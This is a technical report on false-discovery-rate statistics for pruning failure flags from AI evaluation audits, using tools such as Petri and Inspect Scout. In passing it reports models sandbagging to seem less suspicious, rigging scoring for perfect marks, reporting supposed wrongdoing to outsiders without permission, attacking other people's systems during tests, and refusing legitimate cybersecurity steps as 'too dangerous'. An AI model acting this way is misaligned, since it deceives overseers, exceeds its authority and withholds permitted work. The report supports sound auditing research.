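# Controlling false discoveries when auditors prune thousands of failure flags from an AI evaluation

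## How an AI evaluation produces thousands of flags, and what a false discovery is

Companies and government institutes test AI systems by running them through many tasks and simulated situations, then searching the transcripts for misbehaviour. A transcript is the record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. A large evaluation produces thousands of transcripts, and automated detectors mark many of them as possible failures, such as lying to a user, cheating on a test or refusing a legitimate task. Each possible failure is called a flag, and it can concern one transcript or a suspected pattern across many. Some flags are false alarms. Auditors, who may be people or AI agents, narrow the flags down to a shortlist that somebody will act on.

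Statisticians have a well-developed theory for limiting false alarms in long lists of findings. Much of it grew alongside genetics, where one experiment may test 10,000 genes at once. The theorems commonly assume that nobody chooses among the findings after studying the evidence behind them, but auditors of AI systems routinely choose this way.

### Where flags come from

In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits. A researcher writes seed instructions, which are short, plain-language descriptions of a situation to test, such as an AI agent overseeing email at a fictional company and finding evidence of fraud. A second AI model then simulates the surroundings of the model being tested. It sends messages as the user, invents tools and fakes their results, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach.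 Anthropic calls this second model the auditor agent, but this report uses "probing agent" to distinguish it from the auditors who later remove flags from a list. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power-seeking. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones.

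Anthropic's pilot tested 14 models on 111 seeds, which makes 1,554 transcripts at one conversation per pairing. In several, models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, which is a flag of the second kind, a suspected pattern. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the behaviour depended heavily on how much freedom to act the model's instructions gave it. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

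The volume of output has grown since. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 seeds, each run with two different probing agents, for 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judge models each scored every transcript, producing 1,086 sets of scores. Each set covers at least 12 dimensions, so one tested model receives more than 13,000 scores, any of which might be high enough to attract attention. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, has over 170 seeds.

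Flags can also come from transcripts that already exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source library that runs scanners on stored transcripts. A scanner is any automated detector of a pattern in a transcript. Some search for specific text, and others ask a language model a question about the transcript. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and for calls to unavailable tools. Inspect Scout can process thousands of transcripts in parallel.

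In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how practitioners at AISI and elsewhere use such tools. An analyst states the purpose of the analysis, gathers the transcripts into a database, explores them, refines the question and builds a scanner. The analyst then validates the scanner against labels from human raters, who ideally have not seen its output, and uses the results. In their worked example, a model had scored unexpectedly low on a cybersecurity test, so they collected 1,247 transcripts from four models and read a sample. In several cases the agent had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous". A scanner for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed refusals worded differently, so they replaced it with a language-model scanner that sorts each transcript into one of four grades, from no refusal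 to complete refusal.

This is sensible practice, since auditors would probably struggle to find unexpected failures any other way. It also means that they answer a question using the same transcripts that prompted it. Dubois and colleagues warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence and call for systematic statistical analysis afterward.

### How people narrow the pile

Auditors can rarely read every transcript. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a counterpart of AISI, built a panel of three reviewer models because its staff judged it infeasible to review every transcript manually. Each model checks a transcript against a rubric of known ways to cheat and gives anything it finds a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the detections with an average confidence of at least 5.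 That cut-off shortens the list but doesn't measure what share of the reported detections are mistaken. The share can be large. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners often flagged transcripts that human graders then cleared.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, gives the full counts for one small audit of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from such tests and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging and for anything else unusual or concerning. Twenty transcripts, or segments of transcripts, crossed the low thresholds of 1 for sandbagging or 3 for concern. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses on all twenty and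 upheld one. In that case, the tested model had found the answers to its task illegitimately and submitted a worse result than it could have in order to look less suspicious.

So if a flag means that the model was sandbagging, 19 of the 20 flags (95%) were false alarms. But several of those 19 pointed to something real. In two, the model had rigged the scoring system to return perfect marks, and in another four it had found a way to cheat but decided against using it. If a flag means only that something in the transcript deserves a closer look, far fewer were false, so auditors have to define what a flag means before they can count false alarms.

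Some audits are much larger. Later in 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had reached the real internet during tests and attacked other people's systems. A first scan, for traces such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others of similar severity. People can't check every flag on a list this long, so the quality of the final list depends on the rule used to narrow it.

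### Null hypotheses and p-values

The null hypothesis for a flag is the default assumption that it doesn't point to a real problem, for example that "in this situation the model deceives the user in no more than 10% of runs". If that assumption is true, the flag is a null flag, and reporting it is a false discovery.

A p-value is the probability of getting evidence at least as strong as that observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose an auditor suspects deception in one scenario and runs the scenario 20 more times, and the model deceives the user in 6 of the runs. If the null hypothesis is that the true rate is 10%, the p-value is the probability of six or more deceptions in 20 runs at that rate, which is 0.011. Three deceptions would have given a p-value of 0.32, which is negligible evidence against the null hypothesis.

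Everything else relies on small p-values being rare among null flags. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, the probability that a null flag has a p-value of t or less is at most t. A judge model's score has no such guarantee, so auditors have to check whether a deception score of 0.9 is common or rare among harmless transcripts.

When auditors prune a long list of flags, the share of false flags they keep can be much higher than their p-value threshold, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the flag is false. Suppose an audit has 4,000 flags, of which 400 are real and 3,600 are null. The auditors do not know which are which, and they want no more than 10% of their shortlist to be false. They keep every flag with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the p-values of null flags are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 180 null flags pass, since 3,600 × 0.05 = 180. Even if all 400 real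 flags pass as well, the shortlist has 580 entries and 31% of them are false. If only 200 of the real flags pass, 47% are false. Both figures exceed the 10% limit because so many null flags were tested at the 5% threshold.

### Three ways to count false alarms

One response is to aim for no false alarms. The family-wise error rate is the probability that a list contains at least one. It rises quickly with the number of tests. Among 20 independent null flags, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 3,600 such flags, at least one is practically certain. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of flags. For 4,000 flags and a family-wise error rate of 5%, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 4,000 = 0.0000125. With 3,600 null flags, the expected number below this threshold is 0.045, so the chance of any false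 alarm is at most 4.5%.

The Bonferroni threshold can discard most of the real failures. In the test with 20 runs and a tolerated rate of 10%, if each of the 400 real flags reflects a behaviour that occurs in 30% of runs, about 305 of them would reach a threshold of 0.05, which requires 5 deceptions in 20 runs. Only about 19 would reach the Bonferroni threshold, which requires 10. Losing 95% of the real failures to avoid a single false one is a mistake, at least when the shortlist is meant for further investigation.

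The alternative is to limit the share of false alarms. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the number of null flags on the reported list divided by the length of the list. A shortlist of 50 flags with 8 null ones has an FDP of 16%, and an empty list has an FDP of 0. Auditors cannot observe the FDP of their own audit, because they do not know which flags are null, but they can control its average. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the mean of the FDP over imagined repetitions of the whole audit, each with new runs of the model. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed it as a target in 1995.

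A procedure with an FDR of at most 10% limits the average share of false alarms over repeated audits, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular shortlist is 90% sound. If ten repetitions produce nine shortlists with 5% false alarms and one with 55%, the FDR is 10%, which is on target, but most of the flags on that last shortlist are false alarms.

For a long list of candidate failures, the FDR is still usually the better target. Two false alarms among 4 reported flags would discredit an audit, while two among 50 would waste a little reading time, and the FDR rightly treats these cases differently. Controlling the FDR also limits false alarms when the tested model is clean. If every flag is null, any non-empty list has an FDP of 100%, so the FDR equals the probability of reporting anything. A procedure that holds the FDR to 10% would then report nothing in at least nine audits out of ten.

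In the example with 4,000 flags, a 10% target allows about 44 null flags alongside the 400 real ones. A threshold near 0.012 would meet that target if all the real flags passed. But the auditors could calculate this threshold only if they already knew how many flags were real, so a usable procedure has to find its threshold from the p-values.

A list of flags can meet an FDR target even if all its most serious flags are wrong. For example, a list that correctly flags ninety obvious, trivial tool errors and falsely flags ten cases of deception still meets a 10% target. The family-wise error rate is a more natural standard for a flag that could stop a model's release on its own. Neither rate counts the failures that an audit misses. Anthropic's first search for its internet incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident, and no limit on false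 alarms would have prevented that error.

All of the arithmetic above assumes that a fixed rule picks the shortlist from the p-values alone. Auditors instead prune the list by reading transcripts and striking flags one after another. One auditor drops a group of flags because the scenario seems contrived. Another keeps a transcript because the model's reasoning in it sounds sinister, or rewrites a scanner halfway through and runs it again. Each decision may be a good one, but the p-values are computed from the same transcripts, and auditors are more likely to keep a null flag that looks alarming by chance than one that looks dull. What can anyone guarantee about the share of false alarms on a list narrowed this way?

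## What a flag claims and how it can be given a p-value

Each flag needs its own null hypothesis, which takes some care to write because one transcript can support different claims. Suppose a customer-service model tells a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. An auditor who flags the conversation might mean that the model deceived this customer, that it deceives customers too often in this situation, or that it does so more often than the previous version.

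### Three claims and their null hypotheses

| Claim | Null hypothesis | What a false alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| This transcript shows the behaviour | The transcript does not show it | A careful reader who knew the context would clear the transcript |
| The model does this more often than a stated rate | The true rate is at or below the stated rate | The model may well have done it, but no more often than the auditors tolerate |
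| The model does this more often than a baseline model, or more often in one kind of case | The rate is the same in both groups | The gap between the groups arose by chance |

A claim about a single transcript is about something that already happened, so further runs can't settle it. If the model lied to this customer, the flag is correct even if the model never lies again. Whether the null hypothesis is true depends on a label that nobody has assigned yet. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, call this a random hypothesis, because repeating the audit would produce a different transcript and perhaps a different answer. They show that the false discovery rate still makes sense for such hypotheses.

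To claim that a model fails too often, auditors must choose a failure rate to tolerate, which is a matter of judgment. If they tolerate a rate of zero, one confirmed case refutes the null hypothesis and no statistics are needed. That is sensible for attacks on other people's computer systems, but it would be useless for flattery, because probably every model flatters occasionally and every flag would then be correct. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to certify that a model is safe, so its null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the tolerated level. For an auditor's flag, the null hypothesis is that the rate is at or below that level. Failing to reject it does not certify the model as safe, because the auditors may have run too few tests.

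Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't establish whether its rate of bad behavior is high or low. If both models deceive customers in 40% of conversations, a flag for "more deceptive than before" is a false alarm, although anyone deploying the model would want to know about the 40%. If the rate rises from 1% to 3%, the flag is correct even if nobody minds a rate of 3%.

Auditors easily mistake one claim for another, for instance by reading one bad transcript and reporting that "the model deceives customers". The three claims need different evidence, so auditors should report which one each flag represents.

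### Repeated runs and the binomial test

Auditors can test a claim about a rate by running the scenario again. The earlier p-value of 0.011, for 6 deceptions in 20 runs, came from such a binomial test. In general, if the model fails in x of n new runs and the tolerated rate is r, the formula is

p = sum of C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k) over k = x, x + 1, …, n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. The formula uses r because it is the highest failure rate the null hypothesis allows. If the true rate is lower, x or more failures are less likely, so the p-value is conservative.

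Suppose auditors tolerate false refund claims in 2% of conversations, and the model makes one in 4 of 50 new runs. At a rate of 2%, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures are 0.364, 0.372, 0.186 and 0.061. They add up to about 0.982, so the p-value, which is the probability of 4 or more failures, is about 0.018.

The runs have to be independent. If the 50 runs consist of ten versions of the scenario with five runs each, and two of those versions provoke the lie nearly every time, the failures cluster and the binomial p-value for the scenario as a whole is too small. The count also has to exclude the transcript that prompted the flag, because auditors picked the scenario after seeing the model fail in it, so that failure was certain to be there. Three failures in 50 new runs give a p-value of 0.078. Adding the original transcript makes it four failures in 51 runs and lowers the p-value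 to 0.019.

### Shuffled labels and the permutation test

A comparison does not need a tolerated rate. Suppose the new model makes false refund claims in 9 of 40 runs and its predecessor in 2 of 40. If the two models behave alike, the labels "new" and "old" carry no information, and the 11 failures could have fallen under either label. So a computer pools the 80 results, shuffles the labels at random and counts how many failures now fall under "new". It does this m times. If b of the shuffles give a count at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

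p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

With 9,999 shuffles, about 237 would put nine or more failures under "new", which gives a p-value of 238 / 10,000, or 0.024. Auditors can use the same method to test a claim about one kind of case, such as "the model lies more often when the customer has no way to check". They would shuffle the labels "can check" and "can't check" among runs of a single model. The method also works with average scores instead of counts.

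The added 1 matters a great deal for long lists. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published work in genetics often used b / m instead. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, that formula produces about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction. With the same number of shuffles, an audit with 4,000 null flags would get about four. Adding 1 counts the real labelling among the possible ones, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) likewise includes the original arrangement to make the test exact.

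The formula also keeps every p-value at or above 1 / (m + 1). To reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000125 for 4,000 flags, a computer must shuffle the labels at least 79,999 times for each flag. That takes little computation, but small samples also limit how low a p-value can go. With three runs per model, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05 however many times the computer shuffles them.

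Shuffling is valid only if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If the new model was tested on harder scenarios than the old one, a difference in failures may be due to the scenarios rather than the models. When both models have run every scenario, auditors can avoid this problem by shuffling labels only within each scenario.

### Ranking a score among known-benign transcripts

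When a flag concerns a single transcript, there is nothing to repeat or shuffle, and the main evidence is often a judge model's score, such as 9 out of 10 for deception. Rescaling that score to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 doesn't make it a p-value, because nothing in the judge's instructions limits scores of 9 or above to 10% of harmless transcripts.

Judges also tend to reuse a few scores, as Dubois and colleagues warn. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was a phishing attempt. Claude's answers took only 11 different values and GPT-4o's only 10. The researchers used one batch of emails to choose a cut-off for Claude's scores that should flag at most 1% of legitimate messages, but it flagged 4% of them in the next batch.

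The remedy is to compare the score with the scores of transcripts that are known to be harmless. Given n of these, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. Suppose auditors have 499 transcripts that careful readers have confirmed to be free of deception, and the judge gave 7 of them a score of 9 or 10. A new transcript with a score of 9 then has a p-value of (1 + 7) / 500, or 0.016.

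If the new transcript is also harmless and comes from the same source as the other 499, the 500 transcripts are interchangeable, and the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that it ranks in the top eight is therefore 8 in 500. Ties can only make the p-value larger, since the formula counts every benign score that equals the new one. This guarantee about the p-value is a theorem that holds for any judge whose scoring rule is fixed before the comparison. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) builds on it. The p-value is still valid with a bad judge, but real failures are harder to tell from harmless transcripts, so auditors find fewer of them.

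That loss can be large, as the phishing experiment shows. Conformal cut-offs with a 1% target lowered Claude's false-alarm rate from 4% to 0.8%, but also lowered the share of malicious emails it caught from 94% to 88%. With GPT-4o the share fell from 89% to 56%, because its scores took only ten values and left no usable cut-off close to the target. In a separate run that let GPT-4o's answers vary, averaging three scores per email raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share caught from 29% to 73%, with the false-alarm rate still around 0.5%. Auditors who want conformal p-values should probably average several judgments instead of using one round number.

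A conformal p-value, like a permutation p-value, can be no smaller than 1 / (n + 1), but lowering that limit is laborious here because n is the number of transcripts that somebody has confirmed to be harmless. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 4,000 flags would take 79,999 of them.

The guarantee is also an average over all the benign sets that auditors might have collected, and Bates and colleagues stress that an unlucky set makes the p-values systematically too small. At a threshold of 0.05, the true share of null flags that pass will usually be between 2% and 10% with 99 benign transcripts, and between 3% and 7% with 499. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that an unlucky draw shifts all the p-values in the same direction, because every flag is compared with the same set. Bates and colleagues also construct a more cautious p-value that stays valid for a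 chosen share of benign sets, such as 95%, but it detects fewer real failures.

The theorem also requires that a transcript enter the comparison regardless of its score, a condition auditors can easily miss. If they compute p-values only for transcripts that scored 9 or more, every null flag on the list has a small p-value by construction. To avoid this, they can compute p-values for all scanned transcripts and count all of them as tested, or they can apply the same filter to the benign set and rank each flagged transcript only against benign ones that also scored 9 or more.

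Researchers have begun to use conformal p-values on the output of language models, though not always with the full guarantee. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) ranked prompts against 1,000 others that a model had answered without hallucinating. Their theorem requires a larger set than that, and they tuned the final thresholds until the false-alarm rate was 10%, so that rate is a measured result that the theorem does not guarantee.

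### When the judge is biased or the benign set is unrepresentative

Auditors usually use a judge model to decide which runs count as failures, and the effect of its mistakes depends on the test. Conformal p-values depend only on how the scores rank, so they don't change if the judge is equally harsh on every run. For example, adding two points to the score of every flagged and benign run leaves the ranks the same, unless the scores pile up at the top of the scale.

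A binomial test has no such protection. Its result depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless runs that it passes. The rate the judge reports is

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the tolerated rate is 10%, the true rate is 5%, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. The judged rate is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. The null hypothesis is true, but in 1,000 runs the judge will mark about 140 failures, which gives a binomial p-value below 0.0001. Collecting more runs makes a false rejection more likely, because the test compares the judged rate, rather than the true rate, with the tolerated rate.

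If auditors know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that both people and the judge have labelled, and uses them to correct the judged rate. Feng and colleagues instead move the threshold. In place of a tolerated rate r, they test the judged rate against

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r

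which in the example is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%. A judged rate of 14% is below that and no longer counts against the model. They developed the formula for certification, but the conversion also works for an auditor's null hypothesis, provided that the judge flags real failures more often than harmless runs. The test must allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates too. Their theorem limits the probability of a false certification to the chosen level plus an error term that shrinks as people label more examples, so with few labels the guarantee is approximate.

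Comparisons between models are more fragile, because the judge may treat the two models differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, showed it 12.7 points behind (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). Correcting both models' scores with the same estimated error rates widened the false gap to 33 points. A permutation test on these verdicts would correctly reject the hypothesis that the model labels are irrelevant, but the difference it detected would come from the judge's errors. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, which requires people to label transcripts from both.

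Conformal p-values can be too small when the benign set differs from the harmless transcripts under test. Suppose auditors build the benign set from short chats, where 1% of harmless transcripts score 9 or more, and use it to assess long agentic tasks, where 10% do. A null flag from those tasks then gets a p-value of about 0.01 or less ten times as often as it should. Among 3,600 null flags, about 360 would pass a threshold of 0.01 instead of 36. Bista and colleagues state that, in general, if the two groups differ by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in any event's probability between them), the chance of a false alarm at threshold t is at most t + ε. If t is 0.01 and ε is 0.09, that limit is 0.10, ten times the threshold.

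Auditors may build a biased benign set without noticing, because the most convenient source of "known-benign" transcripts is those a scanner has already passed, which by definition have low scores. If every transcript in the benign set scored below 5, every flag that scores 5 or more gets the smallest possible p-value, whether or not it is real. The benign set needs to include harmless transcripts that look alarming, in their natural proportion, so people have to label a random sample of transcripts, including high-scoring ones.

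The same score can also mean different things in different kinds of case. Mohl and colleagues found that a scanner built on GPT-5.4 misclassified the ordinary format of one benchmark, in which a user and an agent exchange several messages, as a leak of information to the agent. Harmless transcripts from other benchmarks would be a poor comparison for its scores on that one. One remedy is to rank each flag only against benign examples of its own type. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks claims made by AI agents managing an energy system, does this for six types of claim. This leaves fewer benign examples for each type, which raises the smallest p-value a flag can receive.

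Any analysis that auditors base on invalid p-values is unreliable. A procedure for controlling the false discovery rate doesn't check whether its p-values are valid, so it will produce a shortlist from invalid ones with no sign of a problem in the output.

### How many of a scanner's flags are right

Many audits skip p-values and treat the scanner's verdict as the finding. The July 2026 study by Mohl and colleagues lets us calculate how often that is a mistake. They built four scanners to find flaws in tests of AI agents: access to the correct answer, an unclear answer format, tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and broken tools. They ran each scanner on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People then reviewed 742 transcripts from a test set that the researchers had not used to develop the scanners. They reviewed a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged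 ones, so the researchers reweighted the results to represent the whole test set.

| Flaw | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 31% |
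| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 69% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 16% |
| Broken tools | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 12% |

The last column is usually called precision, and it is 1 minus the false discovery proportion. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). Readers who find only sensitivity and F1 in a paper can therefore work out the precision:

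precision = F1 × sensitivity / (2 × sensitivity − F1)

For the GPT-5.4 broken-tool scanner, this gives a precision of 0.27 × 0.74 / (1.48 − 0.27), or about 17%, which differs from the study's 16% only by rounding. Roughly five in six of its flags were therefore false alarms, even though it caught 74% of the real cases and passed 89% of the sound transcripts. The estimate is rough because the reviewers confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, and the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 27%. The reviewers also saw the scanners' output, which may have influenced their labels.

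Most of the flags were wrong because broken tools were rare. The figures imply that only about 3% of the transcripts had the flaw, or about 29 in every 1,000. The scanner flags 74% of those 29, which is 21, and 11% of the other 971, which is 107, so only 21 of the 128 flags are right. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. If 30% of the transcripts had broken tools, 74% of the scanner's flags would be right, and if 0.3% had them, only 2% would be.

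The GPT-5.4 scanner for guessing wrongly flagged 14% of sound transcripts, more than the 11% for the broken-tools scanner, yet 62% of its flags were right. Flags from the two scanners are almost equally informative, since each scanner is between six and seven times as likely to flag a transcript with the flaw as one without it. Nearly all of the difference in how often their flags were right arises because the flaw was more common in the guessing test, where about 20% of transcripts had it.

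Jin and Candès report the same problem in drug discovery, where only 3% of the molecules they studied were active against HIV. When they selected the molecules that a model predicted to be active with 90% confidence, about 80% of the selections were wrong. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% were wrong. The confidence level was accurate on average over all the molecules, but not for the few they selected.

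Serious misbehaviour by AI models is often rarer than 3%, so auditors should expect most flags from a scanner of this quality to be false. The share of sound transcripts that a scanner wrongly flags plays the same role as a p-value threshold. For the GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools, that share is 11%. It would have to fall to about 0.24% for false alarms to make up only 10% of the scanner's flags while it still catches 74% of the real cases. A conformal p-value can't be that small unless auditors have more than 400 transcripts confirmed as sound to compare with.

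## Why a standard correction fails once auditors have pruned the list

Auditors with valid p-values still need a threshold. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) showed how to find one without knowing how many flags are real, and its procedure is now the standard correction for long lists of findings. It works when auditors apply it to the whole list. If they prune the list first and then correct only what is left, the result can contain several times as many false alarms as they intended.

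### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Auditors choose a target α for the false discovery rate, such as 10%, and then:

1. sort the n p-values from smallest to largest, so that p(1) is the smallest and p(n) the largest;
2. find the largest k for which p(k) is at most k × α / n;
3. report the first k flags.

Benjamini and Hochberg tried their procedure on a trial that made 15 comparisons between two heart-attack drugs. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. A Bonferroni correction at 5% sets one threshold for all 15 comparisons, 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033, and three pass. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05 / 15. The fourth limit is therefore 4 × 0.05 / 15 = 0.0133, so the fourth comparison, a reduction in deaths, passes too. The fifth p-value is above its limit of 0.0167, and the later ones are above theirs.

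Because the rule uses the largest k, auditors can report a flag even if its p-value is above its own limit. With four flags and a 10% target, the limits are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. If the p-values are 0.03, 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6, the first is above its limit, but the second is below its own, so auditors report both flags.

In the example with 4,000 flags, suppose that 80% of the 400 real flags, or 320, have p-values below 0.009. About 32 of the 3,600 null flags do as well (3,600 × 0.009 ≈ 32), which makes about 352 flags in total. The limit for the 352nd flag is 352 × 0.10 / 4,000 = 0.0088, close to its p-value of about 0.009. The procedure therefore reports about 350 flags, of which about 32 (9%) are null. The Bonferroni threshold for the same list was 0.0000125, about 700 times stricter.

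At a threshold of t, at most n × t null flags should pass on average. If k flags pass, then n × t / k is a conservative estimate of the share that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure picks the largest threshold at which this estimate stays within α. Here the estimate is 4,000 × 0.0088 / 352, or 10%. The true figure is a little lower because only 3,600 of the 4,000 flags are null.

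Benjamini and Hochberg's main theorem is that if the tests are independent, the FDR is at most α times the share of flags that are null, which is 9% here. *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control* notes that the guarantee also covers one kind of positive dependence between p-values. A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, covers every kind of dependence. Benjamini and Hochberg also assume that the hypotheses are "known in advance", an assumption that pruning violates.

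### Pruning first and correcting afterward

Suppose an auditor drops the 3,000 of the 4,000 flags with the weakest evidence and applies the procedure to the remaining 1,000 as if they were the full list. The limit for the kth flag is now k × 0.10 / 1,000, four times as high as before. If 85% of the 400 real flags have p-values below 0.053, then 340 real flags and about 191 of the 3,600 null ones fall below that value. The limit for the 531st flag is 0.0531, so the auditor reports about 530 flags. About 36% of them are null, although the procedure was set to allow no more than 10%.

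The procedure allowed for 1,000 × 0.053 = 53 null flags below the threshold, but there were 191. That allowance is correct only if the p-values of null flags are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor dropped the weakest 3,000 flags, which removed nearly every flag with a p-value above roughly 0.17. The surviving null flags nearly all have p-values below that, so each has about a 30% chance of a p-value under 0.053.

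The damage is worse when nothing is wrong with the model. If 1,000 flags are all null, the procedure reports nothing in 90% of audits when applied to the full list. But if an auditor keeps only the 100 flags with the smallest p-values and corrects for 100, the largest p-value among them is usually close to 0.1. The limit for the 100th flag is exactly 0.1, so all 100 pass in about half of audits. Stricter pruning makes it more likely that the whole list passes. If the auditor keeps only the 80 with the smallest p-values, all 80 false flags pass in about 98% of audits.

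Searches for patterns in a model's errors can likewise find false ones. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes audits that look for kinds of question on which a language model fails unusually often. The audits use decoys, which are fake patterns, to judge whether a finding is stronger than chance. To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors so that any pattern had to be false. On one benchmark, LongBench v2, a search with 100 decoys still made at least one discovery 22.6% of the time. Using 1,000 decoys reduced this to 9.8%.

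Geneticists encountered this problem earlier because they often discard unpromising genes before correcting for the number tested. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) shows that the usual correction stays accurate only if the filter removes null genes evenly across the whole range of p-values. In the paper's simulations, 80% of genes were null and the FDR target was 5%. One filter dropped genes with small differences between the two groups, a quantity closely related to what the test measures. The more genes it dropped, the higher the actual FDR rose. An auditor who removes flags because the transcripts look unconvincing is filtering in much the same way, since the auditor's impression and the p-value come from the same evidence.

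Van Iterson and colleagues also propose checking a filter by shuffling the data so that every hypothesis is null, applying the filter again, and seeing whether the surviving p-values are still evenly spread. This is easy when a program can rerun the filter. It might be feasible with an AI auditor, but hardly with a person who needed a week to read the transcripts.

When auditors prune strictly by p-value, they can fix the problem by still dividing by 4,000, the number of flags before pruning. The limits then don't change, and the procedure returns the same 350 flags as before, because none of the 3,000 discarded flags would have passed. But auditors often don't know what number to divide by. Someone who skims thousands of transcripts, notices thirty suspicious patterns and tests only those has implicitly rejected many others, with no record of how many.

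### When early pruning is harmless

Auditors can safely discard flags before the correction if they use only side information, meaning facts that don't affect the distribution of a flag's p-value when the flag is null. Suppose they drop 3,000 flags because of their topics, without looking at any results, and the remaining 1,000 include 300 real flags. The p-values of the 700 null flags are still evenly spread. If 83% of the real flags have p-values below 0.027, the correction reports about 268 flags, of which 19 (7%) are null. The guarantee holds, but the auditors find 249 real flags instead of the 320 they would have found without pruning, mainly because they discarded 100 real flags along with the null ones.

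Pruning can help when the discarded flags had little chance of reaching significance. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, compared two groups of leukaemia patients on 12,625 genes. They removed the genes that varied least across all 79 patients, ignoring which group each patient was in, then tested the rest. This raised the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Under standard assumptions, the overall variation of a null gene (one that does not differ between the groups) is independent of its test result, so the p-values of the surviving null genes remain valid. Removing genes with a low average level was equally safe, but it reduced the number of discoveries when more than about a quarter of the genes were removed.

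The same idea works for comparisons between two AI models. In the earlier permutation test, with 40 runs per model, shuffling the labels does not change a scenario's total number of failures, so auditors can use that total to decide which scenarios to drop. If a scenario had only three failures in total, its p-value cannot be lower than 0.12, even if all three came from the new model. Dropping every such scenario loses no discoveries and makes the correction milder for the others. Dropping scenarios in which the new model had few failures would not be safe, because the test measures that count.

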